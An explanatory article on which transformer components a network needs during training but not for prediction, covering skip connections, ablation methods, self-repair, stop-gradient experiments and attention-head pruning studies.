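# Transformer Parts Needed for Training and Parts Needed for Prediction

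## Why a network may need a part to learn but not to predict

A transformer is a kind of neural network, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), that now underlies almost all large language models. It consists of a stack of near-identical layers, each built from a few standard components. Researchers can delete some of these components from a trained transformer with little harm to its predictions. Such a component may still be needed during training. In some cases, a model trained without it from the start performs worse than a model that was trained with it and then had it removed.

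A network may need a part to learn but not to predict because the part can have a large effect on how training changes the weights and still contribute little to the trained network's predictions.

### The parts of a transformer layer

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream does no processing of its own.

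Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part holds several attention heads, which run in parallel and are the only components that carry information from one position in the text to another. For position $i$, a head multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value $v_j$. It then computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position by comparing a "query" made from $x_i$ with a "key" made from $x_j$. A softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers summing to one, produces the final weights. The head takes the weighted average

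$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j,$$

multiplies it by another matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. In models that predict text, a mask sets the weights on later positions to zero, since otherwise the answer would leak in.

The outputs of the heads are added together, so deleting a head only removes one term from a sum, and everything downstream still runs. This is largely why experiments that delete heads are so easy to do.

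The feed-forward network applies the same weights to each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, then multiplies the result by a second matrix. Its hidden layer typically has four times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions.

A skip connection around each part adds the part's input $x$ to its output $F(x)$, so the layer passes on $x + F(x)$ instead of $F(x)$ alone. These additions make the residual stream a running sum. Layer normalisation rescales the vector at each position to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. The 2017 design normalised after the addition, but many later models normalise the input of each part and not the stream itself.

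Apart from the mask, nothing so far depends on word order. Shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change the weighted average that a head in the first layer computes. Designers therefore supply positional information, either by adding a vector specific to each position (a positional embedding) to the token's vector or by rotating the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

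### Training and prediction

Prediction is one forward pass through these components. Generating a long text repeats the pass once per token, and the weights stay fixed throughout.

Training is a search for the weights. It starts from random values, runs the forward pass on a batch of examples, and measures the loss, a number that is high when the predictions are bad. It then computes the gradient, the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a small step against it:

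$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Large models repeat this a great many times.

Backpropagation computes the gradients by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss. If a weight in layer 3 affects the loss only through layers 4 to 20, its gradient is a product with one factor for each of those layers, and each factor measures how strongly a layer's output responds to its input. A gradient pathway is a route from a weight to the loss. If a weight has several pathways, their contributions to its gradient add.

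During training, a component contributes to the output and changes the gradients of other components' weights. After training, only its contribution to the output remains.

### A chain of twenty weights

A very small network is enough to show the difference. Take 20 numbers and let the network multiply its input by all of them:

$$f(x) = w_1 w_2 \cdots w_{20} \, x.$$

The task is to double the input, so for $x = 1$ the target is 2, and the loss is $\tfrac12 (f(1) - 2)^2$. Every weight starts at 0.1. The gradient for any one weight contains the product of all the others:

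$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = (f(1) - 2) \prod_{i \neq j} w_i .$$

Nineteen factors of 0.1 multiply to $10^{-19}$. The output is $10^{-20}$ and the error is almost exactly $-2$, so the gradient is about $-2 \times 10^{-19}$. With a learning rate of 0.001, the first step should add $2 \times 10^{-22}$ to each weight. In ordinary double precision, adding a number that small to 0.1 leaves it unchanged, so the weights stay the same at this step and at every later one.

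With a skip connection around each weight, every stage outputs its input plus $w$ times its input, so it multiplies its input by $1 + w = 1.1$. The gradient for one weight now contains nineteen factors of 1.1, and $1.1^{19}$ is about 6.1. The output starts at $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$, so the error is 4.7 and the gradient is about 29. The same learning rate therefore moves each weight by 0.029 in the first step. After about fifty steps, the output is within one per cent of 2 and each $w$ is close to 0.035.

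The skip connections can now be removed by replacing each $1 + w$ with a single weight $v \approx 1.035$. This leaves a plain chain of twenty weights that computes the same function as the chain with skip connections. A plain chain with this structure could not train at all, although it could represent the right answer from the beginning, so the skip connections were needed only to find the right weights.

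Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that the number of steps gradient descent needs to train such chains from standard random starting values grows exponentially with the length of the chain, under mild conditions on the loss. Hardt and Ma (2016), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, studied the matrix version, in which a layer multiplies its input by $I + A$ instead of $A$ ($I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged). With plain layers, every gradient is zero when all the matrices are zero, even though the loss is still high. With $I + A$, as long as every $A$ is small enough that it cannot cancel the identity, the gradient is zero only at an optimal solution.

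However, this example does not show that skip connections are needed for learning, because the plain chain could have trained just as well from different starting values. Since $v = 1 + w$, the loss has the same derivative with respect to $v$ as with respect to $w$, so a training step changes both by the same amount. Gradient descent on the chain with skip connections is therefore the same, step for step, as gradient descent on the plain chain started at 1.1 instead of 0.1. A part counts as *needed for learning* only if training without it, at equal budget and with settings retuned, gives a worse model than training with it and removing it later. Starting values are one of those settings, so the example shows only that a part can help training and then be removed.

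(Starting near 1 is no cure-all either. Shamir proved that if the target is negative, a chain that starts near 1 can still take exponentially many steps. All the weights shrink together, their product collapses, and progress is minute until one of them crosses zero.)

In a real network, the extra branches can do more than shift the starting point. *RepVGG* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does the same with an image classifier. During training, each layer runs a 3×3 convolution (a small filter that slides over the image) alongside a 1×1 convolution and, where the dimensions allow, a skip connection. Each branch has its own batch normalisation, which rescales values using the statistics of the current batch. After training, *RepVGG* algebraically merges all the branches into a single 3×3 convolution.

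| Training of the same final network | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| No extra branches | 72.39% |
| Each filter written as identity plus weights | 73.51% |
| Skip branch | 74.79% |
| Skip branch and 1×1 branch | 75.14% |

Writing each filter as identity plus weights, which is roughly the trick from the chain, recovers less than half of the full gain. Ding and colleagues attribute the rest to the batch normalisation inside the branches, which is non-linear during training, so no single convolution behaves the same way while the weights are changing. All four runs used the same training settings, so a plain network with settings tuned for it might close part of the gap. Similar foldable branches in *MobileOne* (2022), another image network, lowered the training loss as well as the validation loss, which suggests that they made good weights easier to find rather than only preventing overfitting.

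### What weights can compute and what training finds

A network may need a part to learn but not to predict because gradient descent, from a practical starting point, may not reach a setting of the weights that would predict well without that part. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) gives the classic argument that a good setting can exist without training finding it. If layers that pass their input through unchanged are added to a trained network, the deeper network performs exactly as well, so a good solution exists for the deeper structure. Yet when image networks of 18 and 34 layers were trained without skip connections, the deeper one had the higher error, even on the training data. On held-out images, its error was 28.54%, against 27.94% for the shallower one. With skip connections, the deeper network had the lower error, at 25.03% against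 27.88%.

He and colleagues also checked the gradients in the plain networks, found them to be of healthy size, and concluded that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause. The search can evidently fail for reasons other than a product of tiny factors like the one in the chain.

In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) invented a language in which every sequence is a single repeated symbol. They proved that hand-picked weights can bring a transformer's loss on this language arbitrarily close to zero for any vocabulary size. They then trained a transformer with 106 million non-embedding parameters on 41 million tokens of the language. It learned easily when the vocabulary was small, but with 131,072 symbols it did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried, even though each symbol appeared about 300 times in the data.

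Their explanation is the unembedding matrix. The gradient starts with one entry per vocabulary token and must pass back through a vector with only 576 dimensions, so most of it never reaches the layers below. In existing language models, they measured a loss of 95 to 99% of the gradient's norm at that point. A language model of this design needs its unembedding matrix to predict, even though the matrix hinders training, so a part's effect on the output is a poor guide to its effect on training.

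Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, call the general phenomenon an expressivity-trainability gap. They calculated weights that make graph neural networks, which are related to transformers, carry out textbook algorithms exactly, and compared them with the weights that ordinary training finds. A transformer with suitable weights can compute whether a majority of a set of bits are ones, but *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) proves that gradient descent still has a large error after any number of gradient computations that is polynomial in the size of the problem.

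Even when training succeeds, how a network is parameterized influences which of many equivalent solutions it reaches. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-weight network that is almost the chain above, $f(x) = (1 + w_2)(1 + w_1)x$, trained to reproduce its input from noisy examples. Any pair of factors whose product is 1 is a perfect solution, for instance 4 and ¼. Ordinary training continues to drift after reaching such a pair, until the factors are both 1 or both −1. This happens because random batches produce gradients whose expected squared size is proportional to $a^2 + 1/a^2$, where $a$ is the first factor, and finite steps on noisy gradients tend to move the weights toward places where that quantity is low.

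In the version with matrices, when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, training settles on nonzero weights, even under weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Writing each weight matrix as a product of two matrices does not change which functions the network can compute, but it makes the weights collapse to zero even without a penalty. How much a layer contributes to the finished network can therefore depend on details of the training set-up that cannot be seen from the function it computes.

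### The four combinations

A part is *needed for prediction* if removing it from the trained model makes the predictions worse. A part can therefore be needed only for learning, only for prediction, for both, or for neither. The losses below are invented. Lower is better, and the intact model has a loss of 3.0 in every row.

| The part is needed for | Loss after removing it from the trained model | Loss when trained without it |
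|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Prediction only | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Both | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Neither | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The row for prediction only describes a part that the other weights came to depend on because it was there throughout training, even though a model trained without it finds another solution that is just as good. Removing such a part from a trained model does a lot of damage, but this isn't evidence that the next model will need it. In the row for both, removing the part also does damage, but the damaged model is still better than one trained without the part.

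The middle column also depends on when it is measured. Recovery training is further training after the removal, which lets the remaining weights adapt. It may bring 3.2 back down to 3.0, in which case a part that seemed needed for both learning and prediction turns out to be needed only for learning. Anyone who claims that a part is needed for prediction therefore has to specify whether they mean before or after recovery training. The right-hand column requires at least one full, properly tuned training run, and many pruning studies leave it out. There is some case for including attention heads, positional embeddings, layer normalisation, skip connections and deep layers in this table, but several of these cases are disputed.

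## How to test what a part is needed for

To test whether a finished model needs a part for prediction, researchers can delete the part and measure the loss. It is harder to test whether the model needed the part for learning, because that depends on how a different training run would have gone. The available experiments differ in when researchers remove the part and which model they use for comparison.

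### Ablation after training

The cheapest experiment is ablation at the end of training. For attention heads, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) puts a mask variable $\xi_h$, normally 1, in front of each head's output, so that the layer adds

$$\sum_h \xi_h \, W_O^{h} \, r^{h}$$

to the residual stream. Setting one $\xi_h$ to 0 at test time switches off that head and leaves every weight as it was. No retraining is necessary, so it is feasible to test every head of a model in turn.

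Ablating an attention head affects later layers in two ways. They lose the information that the head wrote, and their heads may attend to different positions because their queries and keys have changed. Pattern-preserving ablation removes the second effect. The experimenter runs the intact model once to record all its attention weights, then runs it again with the head switched off and the recorded weights in place. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports that ablation with and without the recorded weights gave similar results in the language models it tested.

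Ablating one head at a time can be misleading if several heads do the same job. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer to label an image by matching it to one of two labelled examples. The second layer had eight heads. Ablating the strongest one lowered accuracy by about 1%, and ablating any other had almost no effect, so every head looked dispensable. But when they ablated every head in that layer except the strongest, the model still reached 98%. The other seven together reached about the same accuracy without it.

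### Zero, mean and other replacements

Ablating a part means replacing its output, and zero is only one possible replacement. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over many inputs, resample ablation uses its output on a different input, and optimal ablation uses whichever constant gives the lowest loss. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector at every position. Later weights have adapted to that vector, so zeroing the head's output makes the model's predictions worse even if the head carries no information about the text. Mean ablation keeps the average vector and removes only what varies with the input.

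How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in each of several grammatical phenomena. In five of seven models, where average activations were close to zero, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, where average activations are often not close to zero, the correlation was 0.541. The same experiment shows why ablations need a random control. Mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%.

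*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer case. Removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. The two methods agree, since the gap between them is smaller than the spread across samples of the test data, which was about 6 points. Removing five random heads lowered the score by about 6%.

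The replacement value should matter more when a test keeps a few components and ablates everything else, because much of the computation then runs on replacement values. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) ran such a test at a single position in the text. The model still produced the same token when the test kept eight selected components and set every other feed-forward unit and attention channel at that position to zero. When the test kept eight random components instead, the model did not produce the same token on any of 115 predictions. This shows that eight selected components are enough when the others output zero, but they may not be enough with other replacement values.

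Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula for what a replacement value does to the signal in a component. They ask a model whether a statement is true, and pair each statement with a partner of the opposite truth value that is otherwise identical. If a neuron has activation $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then replacing the activation with $v$ amounts to a dose of

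$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the paired statement. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Replacing both with their average, 4, gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation sets both to 0, which is a dose of −4 on the true statement and +4 on the false one. Because lower activation means "false" for this neuron, zero ablation produces a strong "false" signal on both statements instead of removing the signal.

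Mean ablation has a milder form of the same problem. If the average over the whole dataset is 4 but one pair has activations of 4.6 and 4.4, replacing both with 4 gives doses of −5 and +5.

### Self-repair

When researchers ablate one part, other parts often make up for some of the loss without retraining. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this self-repair for whole layers. After an attention layer was ablated, later attention layers contributed more to the answer, and later feed-forward layers that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for single heads in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, over a million tokens. It compared how much a head directly adds to a token's score with how much the score falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 2.0 but ablating it lowers the score by only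 0.5, the other parts have made up 1.5. Many heads in late layers showed self-repair, though it was incomplete.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the other parts do not react to a component's removal. On their account, some components act as counterweights, which always push against a signal in proportion to its strength. Suppose one component adds 3 to the right answer's score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1, so the total is 2. Without the first component, the counterweight has nothing to oppose, and the total is 0. The measured drop is therefore 2, although the component added 3 and no other part began compensating for its removal.

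Their evidence is that the counterweights respond in a straight line. They varied the dose on one or two central neurons in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each downstream component $r$. In the range between the neuron's own value and its partner's, they fitted

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A component that switches on only once the signal is lost would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, which marks a counterweight. Lines fitted on three doses predicted the components' responses at intermediate doses fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. These results all come from one true-or-false task, and the components were chosen because their outputs correspond to recognisable words.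 Oskin gives some reason to expect opposing contributions more widely. Across eighteen models, the components' total push against the predicted token was a median of seven times the net push towards it.

(Layer normalisation could produce some self-repair too. With one output missing, the residual stream is shorter, and normalisation scales up what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair* credits part of the effect to this, but Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% in the cases they checked.)

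Self-repair is welcome if the only aim is to make a model smaller, as in head pruning. But a small drop doesn't prove that the part was doing little, and it is unsafe to add up the drops from single ablations. In a small transformer studied in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating four heads one at a time lowered accuracy on a test task from 0.843 by 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247, or 0.366 in total. Ablating all four together lowered it by 0.692. Either self-repair or redundancy among the heads would produce this result. Ablating four other heads from the same layer together made no difference, so the drop depended on which heads were removed.

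### Recovery training and training without the part

Recovery training shows how much of the lost performance the remaining weights can restore, provided the result is compared with an intact model trained for the same extra time. Suppose removing a part raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.20, and recovery training lowers it to 2.95. If the intact model reaches 2.85 with the same extra training, the part still reduces the loss by 0.10, even though the model without it now does better than the original did at 3.00. The length of recovery training also matters, because with enough steps it amounts to a new training run from an unusual starting point.

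The test for learning also requires a model trained without the part. It isn't enough to compare this model with an ordinary one, because the ordinary model had the part while its weights were changing and still has it at the test. The same-architecture comparison avoids this by removing the part from the ordinary model first. Let $a_{\text{kept}}$ be the accuracy of a model that trains with the part and keeps it, $a_{\text{removed}}$ the accuracy of one that trains with it and loses it, and $a_{\text{never}}$ the accuracy of one trained without it. Then

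$$a_{\text{kept}} - a_{\text{never}} = (a_{\text{kept}} - a_{\text{removed}}) + (a_{\text{removed}} - a_{\text{never}}).$$

The last bracket compares two networks with the same structure, so they can represent the same functions. If one performs better, it has better weights, and with everything else equal, those must come from having had the part during training. The first bracket measures how much performance worsens when the part is removed. This depends on how the part is removed, so the split between the two brackets does too.

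### A positional bias that training can fade out

A recent experiment on very small transformers shows how large this dependence can be. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, used a model with two layers, four heads per layer and about 35,000 parameters. Its main task was associative recall: the input lists pairs of keys and values, and the model has to give the value that belongs to a queried key. Each head has a positional bias, a learned table $B$ with one number for each relative distance, which it adds to its attention scores:

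$$S_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + g \, B_{i-j}.$$

The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 0 removes the bias. (The model has a second bias, based on token content, but removing it made almost no difference on this task.)

The model reached an accuracy of 0.772 with the bias in place throughout. Every other result in the table is an average over five seeds (runs with different random starting values) for a network with the gate at zero.

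| How the model trained | Accuracy without the bias |
|---|---|
| With the bias, which is switched off after training | 0.095 |
| Without the bias from the start | 0.091 |
| Bias faded out between steps 600 and 1,050 | 0.734 |
| Bias cut abruptly at step 600 | 0.097 |
| Bias cut abruptly at step 1,050 | 0.293 |
| With the bias to the end, then 2,550 further steps without it | 0.178 |

The gradual fade shows that the bias mostly helps learning, whereas ablation after training alone would suggest that it matters only for prediction. The total gain over the model trained without the bias is 0.681. With ablation, 0.677 of this gain disappears and 0.004 remains as a benefit to learning. With the gradual fade, 0.038 disappears and 0.643 remains.

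Extra training does not explain the advantage of the fade. The faded model trained for 3,600 steps, including 2,550 with the gate at zero. The model that lost the bias only after a full run of 3,600 steps then trained for another 2,550 without it, yet ended far behind. The exact timing of the fade mattered little, since starting it anywhere from step 400 to step 800 gave accuracies between 0.734 and 0.754. In a larger version with about 265,000 parameters, the faded model reached 0.731, and switching the bias back on lowered its accuracy to 0.432, so its weights had evidently stopped relying on the bias.

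Yang and colleagues explain the difference with an argument from continuation methods, which solve a hard problem by starting from an easier one and changing it gradually. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta, g)$ be the loss for weights $\theta$ when the gate is $g$, and suppose that each value of $g$ has a minimum $\theta^*(g)$ close to the previous one. The gradient is zero at a minimum, and it has to stay zero as $g$ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

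$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dg} = -H^{-1} A ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and $A$ is the rate at which the gradient changes with $g$. A change of $\Delta g$ in the gate therefore moves the minimum by about $|\Delta g| \, \lVert H^{-1} A \rVert$. If that distance is small compared with the width of the valley around the minimum, training can keep up. Suppose that the minimum moves 9 units in total as the gate goes from 0.5 to 0. Spread over 450 steps, that is 0.02 units a step. An abrupt cut leaves the weights 9 units away all at once, perhaps in a different valley, from which the gradient need not lead back.

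They explain the finished model differently. It has learned to do the recall through the bias, so removing the bias may leave the gradient with almost no component in the direction that would build a replacement.

The results from different fade schedules fit the argument. Linear, cosine and convex schedules all reached about 0.75, while removal in two jumps reached 0.212. However, Yang and colleagues report no measurements of $H$ or $A$, so the argument remains only plausible. It also doesn't fit well with what they saw inside the model. The heads came to attend strongly to the right value only between steps 1,200 and 1,500, after the gate had already reached zero, so the model can't have had a finished solution by the end of the fade. The fade seems instead to have left the weights where ordinary training could finish the solution.

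The advantage also depends on the task. On Markov induction, where the model has to recall which token followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, the faded model again did well, with accuracies of 0.830 to 0.969 depending on how often tokens repeated. The third task was linear regression, where the model receives inputs and outputs of a random linear function and predicts the output for a new input. Switching the bias off after training roughly doubled the loss, from 0.0656 to 0.1296, but a model trained without it reached 0.0722, close to the faded model's 0.0646. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model without the bias gets almost no useful gradient on recall until some head happens to attend to the right position, whereas it can learn regression from the start.

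The models are tiny and the tasks synthetic, so these results don't show that the same schedule would work on a full language model, although researchers have removed positional embeddings from those too. The paper dates from September 2026, and whether anyone has replicated it is unknown. All the runs share one learning rate, and Yang and colleagues do not report retuning it for the model trained without the bias. Until someone retunes it, the bias only provisionally meets the definition of needed for learning.

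### Ablation at successive checkpoints

Ablating a part at different saved checkpoints shows when during training the predictions depend on it. In the image-matching model of Singh and colleagues, the first-layer heads contributed directly to the model's output early in training. By the end, removing this direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01%, although the second layer still used the outputs of those heads.

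Testing checkpoints can also reveal parts that a test of the final model would miss. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further on maths problems and identified its important heads every 100 steps. When the model learned from worked solutions, new heads became important and mostly stayed so, whereas during reinforcement learning, heads kept gaining and losing importance. Some of this change could be noise in the method that selects the heads. The paper's benchmark ablations were noisy. For example, in a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the supposed reasoning heads raised the score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 40.0 to 53.3, or by four problems out of 30, and so did removing a different set of heads.

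Ablating a part at a checkpoint measures how much it contributes to the output at that point in training, but a part can learn something useful before it improves the output. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) trained a model to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, a task where the loss plateaus for a long time and then drops suddenly. Before the drop, the error on the missing entries was 0.2236 when every head was forced to attend equally to all positions. It was still 0.2246 when the model was given the attention weights of the later, successful model, so even fully trained attention didn't help until the rest of the network had learned more.

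Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, found the opposite order in a transformer with about 600,000 parameters. The model had to use a selector token to choose among several possible answers. In one set-up, the selector began to influence the output at about step 2,750, but the loss did not fall until about step 8,700. At an early enough checkpoint, one head would have looked useless, but zeroing it in the middle of that fall raised the loss by 1.72 nats (the natural-log unit of loss). Zeroing the next most important head raised the loss by 1.07 nats.

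To find out whether having a part early in training affects the final model, researchers have to remove the part at a checkpoint and continue training. Yang and colleagues did this by removing parts abruptly.

### Stop-gradient tests

A stop-gradient test keeps a part's output but blocks the gradient that would pass back through it, to find out whether the output or the gradient helps training. The operation $\text{sg}(x)$ returns $x$ unchanged in the forward pass and has a derivative of zero in the backward pass. If a part adds $P(x)$ to the residual stream, replacing this with $P(\text{sg}(x))$ leaves the model's current predictions unchanged. The part's own weights are still trained, but earlier layers no longer receive any gradient through it. Using $\text{sg}(P(x))$ instead would also freeze the part's weights.

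Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested layer normalisation in this way in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. Their variant computes the same result but treats $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as constants in the backward pass. The translation scores below are in BLEU, where higher is better. All three versions lack the usual learned scale and shift.

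| | German to English | English to Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 34.0 | 28.4 |
| Normalisation with the derivatives of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ blocked | 33.9 | 27.7 |
| Normalisation | 35.5 | 31.6 |

On a larger English-to-German dataset, training diverged for the first two versions and succeeded for the third. Xu and colleagues conclude that normalisation helps mainly through its derivatives, which keep the gradient centred on zero and limit its spread. The pattern was weaker outside translation, and on a parsing task the blocked version did better than the intact one.

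The blocked version may also have performed poorly because its gradient was wrong. For example, the vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so normalisation turns it into (1, −1). Raising the 3 to 3.1 does not change the output, because any two numbers with the larger one first normalise to (1, −1). The true derivative is therefore zero, but treating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as constants gives a derivative of 1, so training adjusts the weights for an effect that does not exist. A bad result in a stop-gradient test could come from removing the pathway or from the error this introduces in the remaining gradient.

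In *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention*, Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026) show that blocking a gradient can harm training even when the forward computation stays the same. Ordinary softmax code subtracts the largest score in each row for numerical safety, and blocking the gradient through that step is harmless because its contributions cancel exactly. Zhu and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a coarse approximation, in which the largest and smallest scores also determine the spacing of a grid of precomputed values. They then blocked the gradient through those two scores. For the first 25 to 30 million tokens, a model with 124 million parameters trained about as well as with exact softmax, so a shorter experiment would not have revealed the problem. After that it fell behind, and the blocked runs ended 0.65 to 3.07 nats per token worse than matching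 runs with the full gradient.

No published study appears to have applied a stop-gradient test to individual attention heads. The closest is *Adapting a Language Model While Preserving its General Knowledge* (2023), which scales down each head's gradient according to the head's importance, without changing the forward pass. It does this to preserve the model's general knowledge during training on text from a new field. The method shows that scaling gradients for single heads is practical, but it does not show whether earlier layers learn from the gradients that pass through those heads.

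### Controls

All these comparisons assume that two runs differ only in the part under test. Several controls are necessary to make that true.

- Both models need the same total compute, counting any recovery training. The size of the budget can itself decide the verdict. When Singh and colleagues trained their model with only one second-layer head active from the start, every version eventually reached the same near-perfect accuracy, but later than the full model. With a short budget, the other seven heads would seem to be needed for learning.
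- The parameter counts should match. A same-architecture comparison ensures this at the end, but the model with the part had extra parameters during training. A further run that spends the same number of parameters elsewhere, for instance on a wider feed-forward network, shows whether any extra capacity would have helped.
- The model trained without the part needs its own learning rate and starting values, because the settings in use usually come from models that had it. In Sahasrabudhe's selector task, the loss fell after 2,100 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and after 7,550 steps at 0.002, and at 0.005 training never converged. With a budget of 5,000 steps, the choice of learning rate alone would separate success from failure.
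- After recovery training, the proper comparison is an intact model that trained for the same number of extra steps.
- Each condition needs several seeds. The time at which the loss fell in Sahasrabudhe's repeated runs had a standard deviation of 22 to 71% of its mean. Larger models can also differ a lot: Oskin trained eight copies of a model the size of GPT-2 small that differed only in starting values and data order. Five ended with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. If one of those three had been the only run without some part, the missing part would have taken the blame.

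## Attention heads: pruned after training, or left out from the start

Two 2019 papers independently found that trained transformers can lose many of their attention heads and still perform almost as well. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* only removed heads from trained models. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) also trained new models with the reduced number of heads from the start, and these did slightly worse than the pruned ones. That comparison is probably still the most direct evidence that transformers need more heads for learning than for prediction, but the differences are small, and the pruned models had received more training.

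### Pruning without retraining

Both groups worked mainly on translation. A translation transformer has two stacks of layers, an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation one token at a time. Encoder self-attention moves information between positions in the source sentence, decoder self-attention does the same within the translation so far, and cross-attention carries information from the encoder to the decoder.

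Michel, Levy and Neubig, who wrote *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, took a large English-to-French model with six layers in each stack and 16 heads in every attention layer. Its encoder self-attention therefore has 96 heads. They zero-ablated these one at a time, and only eight made a statistically significant difference to the BLEU score of 36.05. For four of those eight, the score went up. The largest drop from any one head was 0.53. (At their threshold of $p < 0.01$, 96 tests should produce about one significant result by chance.)

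They also cut single layers down to their best head. This did little harm in most layers, but in the last cross-attention layer it lowered the score by more than 13 BLEU points. When they chose the best head on one test set and measured the damage on another, half of the translation model's attention layers still showed no significant change. The same was true of all twelve layers of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words and then, in this case, to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

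To prune heads across a whole model, they needed an order in which to remove them. Their importance score for head $h$ is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \text{Att}_h(x)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)} \right| ,$$

where $\xi_h$ is the mask variable in front of the head, $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on example $x$. The derivative is the slope of the loss at $\xi_h = 1$, so it gives a straight-line guess at what would happen if the mask went to 0. The absolute value matters. If a head lowers the loss by 0.2 on one sentence and raises it by 0.2 on the next, the plain average is zero, although the head affects both predictions. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all heads at once, and pruning in this order worked better than pruning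 by the drops from single ablations.

They removed the lowest-scoring heads in steps of 10%, and could take out 20% of all heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT without noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. The limit was about 60% on another of BERT's tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews. Later accounts have sometimes inflated these numbers. For example, Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the figure for BERT as 70–90%, with minimal loss of performance.

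The translation model broke down when it lost more than 60% of its cross-attention heads, but it still scored around 30 BLEU after losing 80% of the heads in either kind of self-attention. Michel and colleagues did not retrain the models after removing heads, so these results show what the models needed for prediction before recovery training.

### Learning which heads to close

Voita and colleagues used smaller English-to-Russian models, with six layers per stack and eight heads per layer. Each model had 48 heads of each of the three kinds, or 144 in total. They trained one on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, a yearly translation competition, and another on 6 million pairs of film subtitles.

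They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ and used training, rather than head scores, to determine which gates to close. Ideally the loss would penalize each open gate, but the number of open gates jumps by one as soon as a gate leaves zero and then stays constant, so it supplies no useful gradient. They therefore made the gates random during training, adapting a method for pruning single weights.

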